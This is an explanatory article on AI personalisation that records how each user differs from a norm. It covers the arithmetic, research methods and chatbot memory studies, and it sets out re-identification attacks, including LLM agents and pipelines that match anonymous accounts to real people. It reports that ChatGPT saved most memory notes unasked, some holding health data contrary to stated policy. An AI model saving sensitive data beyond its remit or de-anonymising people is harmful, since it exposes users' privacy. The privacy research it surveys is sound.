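# The risks of AI systems that model how each user differs from the norm

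## What it means to model a user as a deviation from the norm

Many AI systems, from film recommenders to chatbots, keep records about their users and adjust their output to suit each person. This adjustment is called *personalisation*. Some of the records describe a user on her own, while others describe how she differs from other people. These two kinds of record contain different information even when they concern the same habit.

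A chatbot might record that a user "likes long answers" or that she "wants answers longer than 95% of users do". A developer could write the first record after reading a single conversation, but it may be nearly useless, since most users might like long answers. The second record requires data on everyone else, and it shows how far she is from the norm and in which direction. It can also go out of date without any change in her habits, because the arrival of millions of new users who want essays would move her toward the middle.

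The *norm* is the reference point from which a user is said to differ, usually an average or typical value in a stated group. In the 95% record the group is all users of the chatbot. A *deviation profile* is a stored record, in numbers or words, of how one user differs from the norm. *User model* is the wider term: it covers anything a system holds that represents a particular user, and a deviation profile is one kind. Purificato, Boratto and De Luca (2024), in *User Modeling and User Profiling*, went through decades of definitions and concluded that researchers use "user model" and "user profile" interchangeably. (EU data protection law has its own term, profiling, for the automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person.)

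A *generic model* holds no information about individual users and treats them all alike, but its designers still had a user in mind. Rich (1983), in *Users are individuals*, called this person the canonical user, the typical person whose reaction times and eyesight engineers had measured and then designed for. A generic model therefore contains a norm but no deviations from it. Diskint, in *Personalization Is Deviation*, goes further and treats the generic model's reply as the baseline from which personalisation departs. This is a helpful way to picture it, but a chatbot's default reply can differ from what its average user wants. For example, a chatbot may ramble by default while most of its users want short replies.

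### Facts, segments and alarms

A list of facts about a user requires no comparison with other people. In *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) published parts of the summary that OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT kept of him, which he had gotten it to print. One fact in it was "Lives in Half Moon Bay". The summary also gave his average message length as 3,957 and his average conversation depth as 2.5. These figures came with no comparison group, so they are facts about him rather than measurements of how unusual he is. A company that has the same figures for all its users could turn his into deviations by subtracting the average across users.

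A market segment gives many users the same description. ChatGPT's year-end recap for 2025 did this with its "archetypes". One user was labeled a "Navigator", a label that OpenAI applied to 22.9% of its user base, according to India Weekly. The recap also included statements that did describe how a user differed from the norm. In Android Authority's *Not going to lie, ChatGPT's new year end recap made me feel* (2025), the reviewer was in the top one percent for messaging. In TechRadar's *ChatGPT's attempt at Spotify Wrapped is more embarrassing than any song list*, the reviewer was apparently among the first 0.7% of people to use the product.

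An anomaly alarm also starts from a norm. For example, a bank's software compares a card payment with the customer's usual spending and blocks the card if the gap is too large. Purificato and colleagues count anomaly detection in computer security among the applications of user modelling. But an alarm only has to detect whether a gap passes a threshold, and no record of the gap is needed once the customer has confirmed the payment. A deviation profile stores the size and direction of many gaps, including small ones, for later use.

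### Choosing the norm

A user's own data doesn't determine which group should supply the norm. Suppose a patent lawyer likes long answers. This preference is rare among all users but may be ordinary among patent lawyers, so a profile that used patent lawyers as the norm would not record it. The norm could also be her own past. A week of two-line answers would then count as a deviation, even though it made her more like other users, and it might reflect a deadline or an illness.

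Researchers differ in what they compare a user with. Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Makes You Unique*, compare each reviewer with other people who reviewed the same item. *Beyond Isolated Behaviors* (2026) describes a system that keeps one summary of a user's long-term tendencies and another of users who behave similarly. Either summary could serve as a reference point.

People choose norms for themselves as well, usually without noticing. Rich (1979), in *User Modeling via Stereotypes*, cites psychological evidence that people who describe themselves tend to mention whatever sets them apart from the group they are in at the time. Rich's own program, a novel-recommending librarian called Grundy, asked new users for a few words about themselves. The user in the sample session typed, among other things, "unconventional" and "eccentric". Both words are deviation statements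 with the norm left out. (Unconventional compared with whom? Grundy did not have the word in its vocabulary.)

A norm in this statistical sense describes what is common, not what is right or healthy. The everyday word "normal" mixes the two. *Folk Judgments of Normality* argues that people's intuitions about what is normal draw on both the average and the ideal, and Bear and Knobe, in *Normality*, call the notion "part descriptive, part prescriptive". For example, people put average television viewing at about four hours a day and the ideal at two and a half, and the amount they call normal falls in between. A report that places a user "far from normal" will therefore sound to many readers like a criticism, even though it only measures how far the user is from what is common.

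Medicine has the same ambiguity. *Normality and the Ordinary Concept of Disease* observes that philosophical accounts of disease typically assume a deviation from normality, but disagree about whether normality is a matter of frequency or of value. A deviation profile would flag perfect pitch because it is rare, and could miss tooth decay, a disease, because it is common.

### The arithmetic of a deviation

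The simplest model has three terms:

observation = norm + user's deviation + noise

An observation is a single measurement of a user, such as the length of answer she wants on one occasion, scored from 0 to 10. The deviation is the lasting part of her difference from the norm. Noise is anything else that changes the score, such as her mood, her being in a hurry, or a badly worded request.

Recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products, have long modeled users as deviations from a norm. *Recommender Systems Notation* (Ekstrand and Konstan, 2019) gives the basic prediction of a rating as the overall mean, plus the item's deviation, plus the user's deviation. *Dynamic recommender system* (2012) uses the same sum, and *Latent Geometry of Taste* (2026) still accounts for these deviations before it models anyone's specific preferences. Someone who watches only masterpieces will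 give high ratings without being a generous rater, so the system subtracts each film's deviation before it attributes the remainder to the viewer. Likewise, if everyone who asks about patent disputes wants a long answer, a system should attribute that preference to the topic and leave it out of any one user's profile.

How large is her deviation, then? The obvious estimate is her average minus the norm. With a norm of 5 and an average of 8, that gives 3. But if the 8 rests on four requests, some of the gap is probably luck, and the users with the most extreme averages will include many whose luck ran in that direction. Statisticians therefore shrink the gap:

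estimated deviation = n / (n + s²/t²) × (user's average − norm)

Here n is the number of observations. The noise variance s² measures how widely one person's observations scatter around her usual level, and t² measures how widely people's usual levels scatter around the norm. The weight comes from combining two estimates of her deviation. Before any data arrive, the best estimate is zero, with variance t². The gap between her average and the norm is a second estimate, with variance s²/n. Weighting each estimate by the inverse of its variance gives the fraction above.

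Let s² = 4 and t² = 1, and suppose her average stays at 8 however many observations there are:

| Observations (n) | Weight | Estimated deviation | Estimated level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 5.6 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 6.5 |
| 36 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 7.7 |

Since s²/t² is 4, the estimate is the same as if she had supplied four extra observations, all exactly at the norm. With four real observations, the estimate falls halfway between their average and the norm. With thirty-six, the imaginary ones have little effect. The estimate also moves less toward the norm when people differ more. If t² were 4 instead of 1, four real observations would give an estimated deviation of 2.4.

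Ekstrand and Konstan's formula for the user's deviation has this form. It divides the sum of the user's differences by the number of ratings plus a constant, and the two formulas agree if that constant equals s²/t². Grundy did something similar in 1979 without the algebra. It gave every new user a stereotype named ANY-PERSON, with middling values on almost every trait and very low confidence in each, so that anything specific about the user could override them immediately.

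Across all users taken together, the pull toward the norm makes estimates more accurate. For an unusual person it has a cost. If her true deviation really is 3, four observations will on average lead the system to treat her as half as unusual as she is. And the pull is toward whichever norm the developer picked. Replace all users with patent lawyers, give them an average of 7, keep the variances, and the same four observations produce an estimated level of 7.5 instead of 6.5. (In so narrow a group t² would probably be smaller, which would strengthen the pull.)

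### Stated or inferred, explicit or implicit

Content in a profile is *stated* if the user supplied it and *inferred* if the system derived it from what she wrote or did. Borgman and Plute's *User Models for Information Systems* lists this old distinction among the basic ways to classify user models. Rich favoured inference, arguing that people are unreliable about themselves and do not want to answer a lot of questions before they can start. But Rich recognised that most of the model then consists of guesses, so the system also has to store a confidence rating for each one.

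ChatGPT's memory feature shows the mixture in practice. It saves short notes about a user and feeds them into later conversations. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 such notes from people who had donated their chat histories, and used a language model to grade each note against what the user had written. The model rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. One participant asked for "bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT saved the note "User likes Nirvana", which is a fair guess but not something the participant had said. The 9% may be somewhat too high, because some notes drew on uploaded files that the grading model didn't have.

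A system may keep what users tell it without being asked to. Dash and colleagues found that only 4% of the notes came from a request to remember something, though they searched for words such as "remember" and "save" and would have missed requests worded differently. Garimella, in *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, reported a share of 0.6% in a larger set of 12,112 notes from 766 users.

Profiles also differ in whether people can read them. An *explicit* profile is stored as readable words or labelled numbers, while an *implicit* profile exists only inside a neural network, as unlabelled numbers. (Usage varies. Rich uses these terms to mean stated and inferred, while Dash and colleagues use them to mean requested and unrequested.) *Latent Inter-User Difference Modeling for LLM Personalization* (2025) represents the differences between users implicitly. *Unlocking Latent Personalization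 in LLMs* (2026) also represents each user by unlabelled numbers, and tests whether they are specific to that user by replacing them with the average over the training users. That average is also a norm, although it isn't described in words.

A user can inspect and correct an explicit profile. Willison could browse ChatGPT's older saved notes and delete the ones that did not help. The summary of past chats that OpenAI added in April 2025 took that control away, and Willison needed a specially worded prompt to see that it gave prominent space to his fondness for pelicans. A user can delete a wrong line from a readable list, but she cannot do the same with one unlabelled number among hundreds. Outsiders can also audit a profile written in plain words, as Garimella and Dash and colleagues did with the saved notes.

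Readability also helps anyone else who gets hold of the profile. Garimella points out that someone who wanted to learn about a person's life quickly would take the memory file rather than the long chat history. An employee can copy that file, a company can sell it, a court can subpoena it and a thief can steal it, and none of them needs the system that wrote it. *POPI* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents this portability as a strength. Its method infers a readable summary of a user's preferences once and reuses it with different language models, including commercial ones. An implicit profile is harder to use elsewhere, because its numbers mean little outside the network they were made for. A casual reader would learn little from it, but the company that runs the network can use it without reading it.

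Most of what such files hold is mundane. About 65% of the notes in Garimella's set contained nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a fact about how someone works. But even mundane entries can contribute to four risks. A rare combination of deviations can single a person out and link data without her name back to her. A company can use her ordinary habits to infer a sensitive trait she never disclosed, such as an illness or her religion. Anyone who knows how she differs from other people can use this to manipulate her. And an employer, insurer or shop can discriminate against her because she differs, or because a deviation is a proxy for a trait such as disability.

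## How AI systems build and store these profiles

To build a deviation profile, a developer needs data on the user, data on other people, and a way to compare the two. Researchers have made this comparison in ordinary words, with lists of numbers, and by fitting personal weights to a user's choices. The memory features of commercial chatbots save notes about each user without making the comparison. Language models also form an estimate of their user during a single conversation, even if the developer stores nothing.

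| Method | What it holds about a user | Does it compare her with others? |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison in words | A written paragraph | Yes, with four other reviewers of each item |
| Comparison in vectors | Unlabelled numbers | Yes, with all other reviewers of each item |
| Personal reward model | A short list of weights | Yes, with weights fitted to all users |
| Chatbot memory | Saved notes | No, it only accumulates facts |
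| Network activations | Numbers that last for one conversation | Not by design, but they split into an average user and a remainder |

### Comparing users in words

Qiu and colleagues designed a method called Difference-aware Personalization Learning and tested it on one task, writing the review that a particular Amazon customer would write of a book, film or album. A language model receives the item's title and description, along with the customer's actual star rating and headline. It then writes the text of the review, which the researchers compare with the real one.

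The method starts with a keyword search for the eight past reviews by this customer that best match the new item. Each of the eight reviewed items may have hundreds of other reviewers, so the method picks four per item as comparison users. To do this, it turns every review into an *embedding*, a list of numbers arranged so that similar texts get similar numbers, and sorts the item's reviews into five clusters. It then picks the most central reviewer from each of the four clusters that don't contain the customer's own review.

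Next, a language model receives the customer's review alongside the four others and lists the differences in writing style, emotional style and semantic style. Writing style covers word choice and sentence structure, emotional style covers whether the tone is positive, negative or neutral, and semantic style covers how informative and coherent the review is. After repeating this for all eight items, the model condenses the eight lists and the customer's eight original reviews into a short profile. The final prompt contains the profile and the past reviews, with an instruction to write the new review.

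This norm is odd because it leaves out the customer's own cluster, the people who write most like her. A customer who reviews films the way most people do would still get a list of differences, because the method would compare her with users from four clusters with less common styles. Each comparison user also counts equally, regardless of the size of the user's cluster.

Finished profiles also tend to leave out the comparison. One sample profile describes a film reviewer who is straightforward and conversational, likes lighter superhero films, prefers Marvel's to DC's, and enjoyed two DC films "more than many other critics". Only the last remark explicitly compares the reviewer with others, so a reader could not tell whether a conversational tone is rare among film reviewers or nearly universal.

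For CDs and vinyl, the overlap in words between the generated and real reviews (on a scale from 0 to 1) was 0.240 when the model had no information about the customer, 0.291 when it received only her past reviews, and 0.307 with the full method. About three quarters of the improvement therefore came without any comparison. The best rival method reached 0.299. Averaged over all the measures for that category, the full method beat the best rivals by 4.29%.

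For books, the full method's advantage in overlap nearly disappeared with a larger language model (0.3338, compared with 0.3337 for past reviews alone), though it still did slightly better on two other measures. Choosing the four comparison users at random, instead of by cluster, also made little difference.

Qiu and colleagues then asked whether unusual customers gain more. They averaged the embeddings of all customers, measured how far each customer was from that average, and split the customers into a nearer and a farther half. The farther half gained considerably more. However, the baseline in this test was a model with no information about the customer, so the result shows only that personalisation in general helps unusual people more. That makes sense, since a generic review would fit them worst. The test doesn't show whether they also benefit more from the comparison with other people.

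Qiu and colleagues warn that such detailed profiles could be used for surveillance or targeted manipulation. To save time, they also propose computing the differences in advance and storing them in each user's memory, and they mention that other tasks might need further headings, such as personality traits. Both changes would increase these risks, because a stored profile can leak and a personality profile would be more useful to a manipulator than notes on sentence length.

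In a November 2025 follow-up, *Unveiling Inference Scaling for Difference-Aware User Modeling in LLM Personalization*, Chen, Bai and colleagues replaced the fixed headings with ones that a language model chose and defined itself. The model also explained the differences it found, and a second pass then discarded the invalid ones. *Inference scaling* means using more computation when a model is in use, in this case for long reasoning before each answer. On books, the method scored up to 23.0% higher than that of Qiu and colleagues on BLEU, a measure of matching word sequences.

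That figure comes from comparing a 32-billion-parameter model with their 14-billion-parameter one. At equal size, the gain was about 11%, and an ordinary model without the long reasoning gained nearly 10%, so most of that gain seems to come from the free headings and the checking step. For CDs and vinyl, the best gain was about 5%.

With free headings, any unusual detail of a reviewer's life that appears in her reviews can also become an entry in her profile. One of the sample notes records that a reviewer brings in personal experiences, such as listening to true crime podcasts. The three headings of the earlier method would mostly have confined the model to describing how the person writes.

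### Comparing users in vectors

A comparison in words loses whatever the language model fails to mention. *Latent Inter-User Difference Modeling for LLM Personalization* describes a method that compares customers by arithmetic instead, called Difference-aware Embedding-based Personalization. It uses the same Amazon data and turns each review into an embedding, or vector. For an item with m other reviewers, it calculates:

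difference = [(user − peer 1) + (user − peer 2) + … + (user − peer m)] / m

The user's vector appears m times in the sum, and dividing by m leaves it once. The formula therefore simplifies to:

difference = user − average of the peers

This is the norm-plus-deviation formula of the previous section, rearranged, with the item's other reviewers supplying the norm.

Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, one for how warm a review is and one for how detailed. (Real embeddings have many more, all unlabeled.) A customer's review of a novel scores (2, 8). Three other people's reviews of it score (6, 3), (8, 4) and (7, 5), which average (7, 4). Her difference from that average is (−5, 4), so her review was more detailed and much colder than theirs. Now suppose the novel was bad and the others averaged (2, 4). The same review would give a difference of (0, 4), with a zero for warmth because the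 others were, on average, just as cold about the book.

The formula doesn't account for how much the peers differ among themselves. A gap of 5 is unusual if the others all score between 6 and 8, but ordinary if their scores run from 0 to 14. It also doesn't account for chance. The previous section's formula would shrink a gap based on a single review, whereas this one keeps it at full size, although later training may partly compensate for this.

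The method keeps two vectors for each past review, the customer's own and the difference. Both contain a lot of information unrelated to how she writes, so a *sparse autoencoder* filters them. An autoencoder is a pair of small networks. The encoder compresses a vector into a shorter one, and the decoder tries to rebuild the original from it. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt vector, so the shorter one has to keep the main information. In a sparse autoencoder, training also penalises the encoder for using too many of the shorter vector's numbers at once, so only a few are active for any given review. A further penalty applies when the language model predicts the customer's real review badly, which favours features that help the model write like her.

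A language model handles text as a series of vectors, one for each word or fragment of a word. Another small network converts the customer's filtered vectors into the same format, and the program inserts them into the prompt beside the text of her past reviews. The language model stays *frozen*, meaning that training doesn't change its parameters. All customers share one autoencoder and one converter, so the developer only has to compute a new customer's vectors to add her.

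With a 7-billion-parameter model, this method outscored every rival, including those using a 32-billion-parameter model. Its single-word overlap averaged 5% higher than the strongest rival's, and its BLEU score was 83% higher. But most of the rivals relied on prompts alone, while this method's small networks were trained on Amazon reviews, which probably explains part of the gap.

Removing one vector at a time shows more clearly how much the comparison adds. When the prompt included the text of past reviews, adding the difference vector to the customer's own vector raised METEOR, another measure of overlap, by 1.5% for books, 2.1% for films and television, and 4.2% for CDs and vinyl. Without the text, the gains were 30%, 15% and 8%, respectively. So a difference vector helps most when the system no longer has the person's own words. A company that deleted a customer's reviews but kept the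 vectors would still have something useful, though its imitations of her would be much worse.

### Learning a user's weights from her choices

A *reward model* is a program that scores possible outputs by how much people would like them. Developers use the scores to train or steer another model. When one scoring function serves all users, opposite preferences cancel out. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the example of one user who prefers a formal answer to a casual one and another who prefers the reverse. A function fitted to both users scores the two answers almost equally and satisfies neither user. A personal reward model avoids this by combining scoring functions shared by all users with a few weights specific to each user.

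In *Personalize at Test Time*, Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026) first built a set of dimensions for describing images that is the same for all users. A vision-language model checked 50,000 images for about 512 attributes, such as art styles, colour palettes and moods, and an autoencoder compressed these attributes into 50 dimensions. Another network learned to score any image on each dimension. A user's taste is then a list of 50 weights, each positive if she likes more of that dimension and negative if she likes less.

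The weights come from choices between two images made for the same prompt. The method assumes that the probability of choosing image A over image B is:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Here d is the difference between her total scores for images A and B. The program calculates d by subtracting B's score from A's on each dimension, multiplying each difference by her weight for that dimension, and adding the results. It then searches for the weights that make her recorded choices most probable.

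Each user's list of weights is the sum of two lists, G and b. Everyone shares G, which captures what people in general like, and b is the user's own deviation from G. The fitting procedure penalises large deviations, so the weights of a user who has made few choices stay close to G. This penalty plays the same role as the shrinkage in the previous section.

For example, if the two dimensions are colourfulness and ornament and G is (1, 0.5), a user with a deviation of (−1.8, 0.3) has weights of (−0.8, 0.8). If image A scores 1 higher than image B on colourfulness and 0.5 higher on ornament, d is 1.25 with the shared weights, and the probability of choosing A is 78%. With her weights, d is −0.4 and the probability falls to 40%. The system would show her image B, even though most people would prefer A.

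Bai and colleagues tested this on 631 people from a public collection of such choices, holding back 50 choices per person. Personal weights predicted about 77% of the held-back choices, compared with 69.5% for one set of weights shared by everyone. Most of these people had supplied more than 60 other choices from which to learn their weights, but personal weights also beat shared ones by at least 5.5 percentage points among the 66 people who had supplied only 11 to 20. Someone could make that many choices in a few minutes without knowing that she was describing herself.

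Fitting G and b together raised accuracy by about one point for people with 21 to 30 choices but did not raise it for those with 11 to 20. This result is weaker evidence against using a norm than it looks, because the alternative method also pulled each person's weights toward a shared set.

The weights can also steer an image generator. The program repeatedly adjusts the generator's random starting noise so that the finished image scores higher for that user. GPT-5.5, a language model given examples of the user's past choices, preferred the result to an unpersonalised image in 63% of comparisons. The users' own preferences between these images are unknown.

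The gains have been smaller for text. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives every user the same starting weights on two scoring functions, then adjusts them slightly using each user's own examples. The size of this adjustment is in effect the user's deviation, although the starting weights are chosen to make quick adjustment easiest and need not represent the average user. On a set of 1,287 people with about six conversations each, half of them set aside for testing, accuracy was 65.3%, compared with 64.4% for one model shared by everyone and 50% for random guessing. With 50 choices per new user between summaries of Reddit posts, accuracy was 69.6%, compared with 67.8% for the shared model.

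The averages hide large differences between people. Accuracy was about 38%, worse than a coin toss, for the tenth of the conversation users whom the method predicted worst. Some of that is luck, since each person had little test data and the researchers chose the worst tenth by their scores. But the other methods did even worse on their hardest users, and Cai and colleagues had given such users extra weight in training. A profile built from a few examples can lead a system to make confident but wrong predictions about somebody whose preferences are unusual or inconsistent.

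### What chatbots save

Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude have memory features too, but ChatGPT's saved notes are the best documented. ChatGPT stores them using a separate tool named "bio". Dash and colleagues searched donated chat logs for the tool's confirmation message and found 2,050 notes from 65 of the 80 donors. In the conversations that produced notes, about one in eleven user messages led to one.

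ChatGPT created 96% of the notes without a detectable request from the user. Under OpenAI's policy, ChatGPT may do this when the information might be useful later, but it should not save sensitive information unless the user asks. Yet 7% of the notes contained data from categories that EU law specially protects, most often health, and 35% of participants had at least one note containing information about their health.

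Personal data as EU law defines it, a broader category that includes even names, appeared in 28% of the notes. These percentages are rough because the language model GPT-4o did the labelling, and when two of the researchers labelled 100 notes themselves, they agreed with it only 74% of the time on average.

Dash and colleagues also report that 52% of the notes contained psychological information, but they defined this broadly enough to include many everyday preferences and goals. They counted a note if it recorded any of seven kinds of mental state. Nearly three quarters of the notes they counted recorded a desire, such as wanting to learn Spanish. Only 14% recorded an emotion, but some of these are intimate. One is about a user who has felt lonely at times despite having friends and family.

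The notes mostly reflect what users wrote. On average, 84% of a note's words also appeared in the user's earlier messages or notes. That is weak evidence of accuracy, because common words will turn up in any long history, and only 47% of the words appeared in the message that triggered the note. The grading reported in the previous section is better evidence. All these results come from regular users, mostly men in the United States and Europe, each with at least 100 conversations.

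No step in this process uses information about other users, so the notes are a collection of facts, not a profile of how the user differs from the norm. A few notes do imply a norm, however. One records that a user did not know what a Gantt chart was, and ChatGPT would probably not save a note that a user did know.

OpenAI has since changed the feature and added a separate summary of past chats, which the study's counts don't include. Dash and colleagues also trained open models to imitate ChatGPT's note-taking, for a proposed tool that would warn users before they reveal something sensitive.

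### User models inside the network

A language model forms a picture of its user even when memory is switched off. As it processes a conversation, it computes long lists of numbers called *activations*, which contain information about who seems to be writing. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) extracted this information from three small open models. They looked for 13 attributes, including gender, continent, income, political orientation, emotional state and trust in AI.

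Researchers first gave each model a conversation and asked it multiple-choice questions about the user. The probabilities it assigned to the answers count as its "beliefs", which may be false. The researchers then compressed the activations at one point in the network from about 4,000 numbers to 128. A second copy of the model received these 128 numbers and the same questions, but not the conversation. Training adjusted the compression until the second copy gave nearly the same answers as the first. Since the second copy had no other information about the user, the 128 numbers had to contain what the first had inferred.

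Researchers can also edit these numbers. In one of the models, editing them to switch an attribute, for example from male to female, changed 78% of the model's answers about that attribute, compared with 21% for editing the original activations. The edits were not very precise, since answers about the other attributes changed 37% of the time. They also affected ordinary replies. Lowering a user's inferred income from middle to low made the model's travel suggestions cheaper.

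Nobody designed these models to compare users, but each user's vector still combines a shared norm with an individual deviation. The vectors all point in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity to the average vector of about 0.9 (1 would mean identical directions). That leaves only about a fifth of a typical vector's squared length (1 − 0.9² = 0.19) to represent how the user differs from the norm.

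Holmov and colleagues call the average vector the "default user". The models' answers described this user as male, European, middle-income, apolitical, emotionally neutral and well-intentioned, though the models were highly confident only about the last trait. The default user resembles the canonical user that Rich described in 1983, but it emerged from training rather than from a designer's assumptions. The researchers' choice of conversations probably also shaped it.

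The part specific to each user was similar across the three models. User vectors could be moved from one model to another with a single rotation and rescaling. When two models had made different inferences about a user, the receiving model's inference changed to match the other's 53–54% of the time, compared with 30% for a random rotation. This suggests that implicit profiles are easier to use outside the network they were made for than the previous section described, at least between small models of similar size.

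Such a vector normally lasts only as long as the conversation, but a developer could save its 128 numbers for each user in very little space. In *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory*, Jumle (2026) tested a related kind of memory. Jumle recorded how a sentence such as "I can't stand jazz music" changed a model's activations, stored the change, and added it back in a later conversation about music. The results depended heavily on the baseline Jumle subtracted to measure the change.

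When Jumle subtracted the activations for a sentence about being a huge jazz fan from those for a sentence about disliking jazz, later replies moved away from jazz, as they should. When he instead subtracted the average for sentences about disliking rock, classical and other kinds of music, later replies moved toward jazz, because the subtraction removed the shared dislike and left the topic of jazz. The same pattern held on average across eight dislikes in two models. Jumle compared sentences rather than users, but a user's difference vector has the same weakness, because it loses whatever she has in common with her comparison group.

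Facts fared worse than preferences, and written notes still work much better for remembering facts about people. The models correctly used a stored fact, such as the name of the user's dog, in at most 15% of replies, compared with 96–98% when the fact was in the prompt as text.

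## Why unusual features single a person out

A company can delete the names from any of these profiles before anyone outside the company sees them. How well this protects users depends on the difficulty of *re-identification*, which is linking unnamed or pseudonymous data to the person it comes from.

Suppose an attacker has one nameless profile and wants to know which of a million users it describes. The fact that this user owns a phone rules out almost nobody, while the fact that she keeps bees rules out nearly everyone. *Surprisal* measures how much a feature narrows the search:

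surprisal = −log₂(p)

If a share p of people have a feature, knowing that someone has it gives log₂(1/p) bits of information about who they are. Each bit halves the number of candidates, so a feature found in half of all people gives 1 bit, and a feature found in 1 person in 1,024 gives 10. Picking one person out of a million takes about 20 bits.

The table shows two searches, one using three rare features and the other using three common ones. The features are assumed to be independent, meaning that people who have one are no more or less likely to have the others.

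| Share of people with the feature | Surprisal (bits) | Candidates left out of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 6.6 | 10,000 |
| then 1 in 50 | 5.6 | 200 |
| then 1 in 20 | 4.3 | 10 |
| 90% | 0.15 | 900,000 |
| then 80% | 0.32 | 720,000 |
| then 70% | 0.51 | 504,000 |

The rare features carry 16.6 bits in total, enough to narrow a million people to about ten, while the common ones carry 1 bit and leave about half a million. But lacking a common feature can be informative. Learning that someone lacks the feature that 90% of people have provides 3.3 bits, which would on average cut the ten remaining candidates to one.

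Real features are seldom independent, so adding their bits usually gives the wrong total. Suppose the first rare feature is being a lawyer, the second is reading law blogs, and half of all lawyers read them. Once someone is known to be a lawyer, learning that they read law blogs adds 1 bit instead of 5.6, and the three features leave 250 candidates instead of 10. Features that rarely go together, such as being vegan and hunting, give more bits in combination than the sum of their separate bits.

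A deviation profile keeps a user's uncommon features, which are the most useful for identifying them. It leaves out what they share with most people, which would do little to help an attacker identify them. A user near the norm has a nearly empty profile that could belong to thousands of others. Deleting the name therefore protects the most unusual users least, because their profiles match the fewest other people.

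Whether a feature is rare depends on the group the attacker has to search, which may not be the group the developer used as the norm. *Assessing metadata privacy in neuroimaging* (2025) gives the example of a public set of brain scans from people with brain tumours. An attacker who knows this can start with the small population of tumour patients instead of the whole country, so even ordinary details about a participant narrow the search quickly.

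Studies support the claim that unusual people are easier to single out. *Empirical Evaluation of Structured Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* (2025) tested attacks on synthetic data, artificial records that a model generates to resemble real ones. On one dataset, most attacks performed poorly once the researchers had removed the outliers from the model's training data. *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?* (2025) examined the movements of 100,000 people in Japan. About 2,000 of them had visited a map square where the data showed no one else, which makes them easy to isolate.

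### Films and phone masts

In 2006 Netflix published about 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers, with their names removed, for a contest to improve its recommendations. *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008) showed that someone who knew a few of a subscriber's ratings could usually find the rest. The paper's program compared the known ratings and dates with every record, giving obscure films more weight than popular ones. It accepted the best match only if that record scored well above the second best.

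Two ratings, with dates accurate to within three days, were enough to single out 68% of subscribers in the Netflix dataset. Eight ratings were enough for 99%, even if two were wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks. Narayanan and Shmatikov also searched the dataset for a few dozen users of IMDb, a public film site, and found what appeared to be the records of two. They could not confirm these matches, but one scored 28 standard deviations above the next-best candidate. That user's private ratings gave clues to his politics and religion.

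Obscure films helped the program single out subscribers, but a subscriber didn't need obscure taste overall. About 90% of subscribers had rated at least five films outside the 500 most popular. Unusual people are the easiest to find, but people who are average in most ways are also at risk because they usually have a few rare features too.

Location data show that common features can also form a rare combination. Thousands of people may pass a phone mast in an hour, but few of them also pass the same three other masts at the same times. In 2013 Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues found that four places and times singled out 95% of people in a dataset of 1.5 million. The share was about 75% in Shenzhen, according to *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research*. *The Third-Party Access Effect* (2026) reports that knowing just four of the minutes when a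 pupil was active singled out 91% of pupils in one school software log. It cautions that some pupils face a higher risk than such averages suggest.

The privacy researcher Khaled El Emam objected that such figures come from small datasets, and estimated that four points would single out only about 1% of people in a dataset of roughly 20 million. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021), in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, tested his method on data for which they knew the answer. From data on 200,000 people, the method predicted that two points would single out 30% of a million people, but the true figure was about 70%. Their own model, extrapolating from one million people, estimated that four points would single out 93% of 60 million, though the minimum they could prove was only 22%.

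### Matching accounts with language models

The Netflix attack needed data in neat columns and a program written for the purpose. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave general-purpose AI agents a smaller version of the task, with instructions in plain language. The agents had to identify one of 1,000 subscribers from two slightly inaccurate ratings. GPT-5 succeeded 79% of the time and Claude 4.5 succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 56–60% for the original 2008 method.

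Most of what people reveal online is ordinary text, which the older method cannot use. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that matches accounts from their text alone. A language model first extracts details about each account's owner, such as a job, a town and hobbies. The system then uses embeddings to search for candidates with similar details. Next, a language model compares the most similar candidates and picks one or none. Finally, the system ranks its matches by confidence and discards the doubtful ones. A written deviation profile would save an attacker much of the first step, because it already lists what distinguishes the person.

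The researchers tested the system on three datasets:

- **Hacker News and LinkedIn.** Given 987 profiles from LinkedIn, a professional network, the system had to find each person's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News, a technology forum. These people had linked the two accounts themselves, and the researchers removed the links, names and other direct identifiers.
- **Film forums.** The researchers split the film discussions of 9,781 users of the site Reddit into two profiles, one from the largest film forum and one from smaller forums. The system had to pair them up again.
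- **Before and after.** They split other Reddit users' comments into an earlier and a later profile with a gap of a year between them. The system had to match 5,000 earlier profiles to 10,000 later ones.

*Precision* is the share of the system's guesses that are right. *Recall* is the share of people with a true match whom the system matches correctly. Requiring the system to be more confident before it guesses raises precision and lowers recall, so the table gives recall at a fixed precision. The older method is adapted from the Netflix attack.

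| Test | Older method, 99% precision | New system, 99% precision | New system, 90% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News and LinkedIn | 0.1% | 45.1% | 54.2% |
| Film forums | 0% | 2.8% | 8.5% |
| Before and after | 0.2% | 38.4% | 67.3% |

Part of the gap arose because the older method had little information. In the before-and-after test, for example, it knew only which forums each person had posted in. The comparison was fairer for film forums, where both methods started from the same extracted ratings and dates, but the new system found few people there. Nearly half of these users had only one film in common between their two profiles. At 90% precision, recall was 3% for that group and 48% for users with ten or more films in common.

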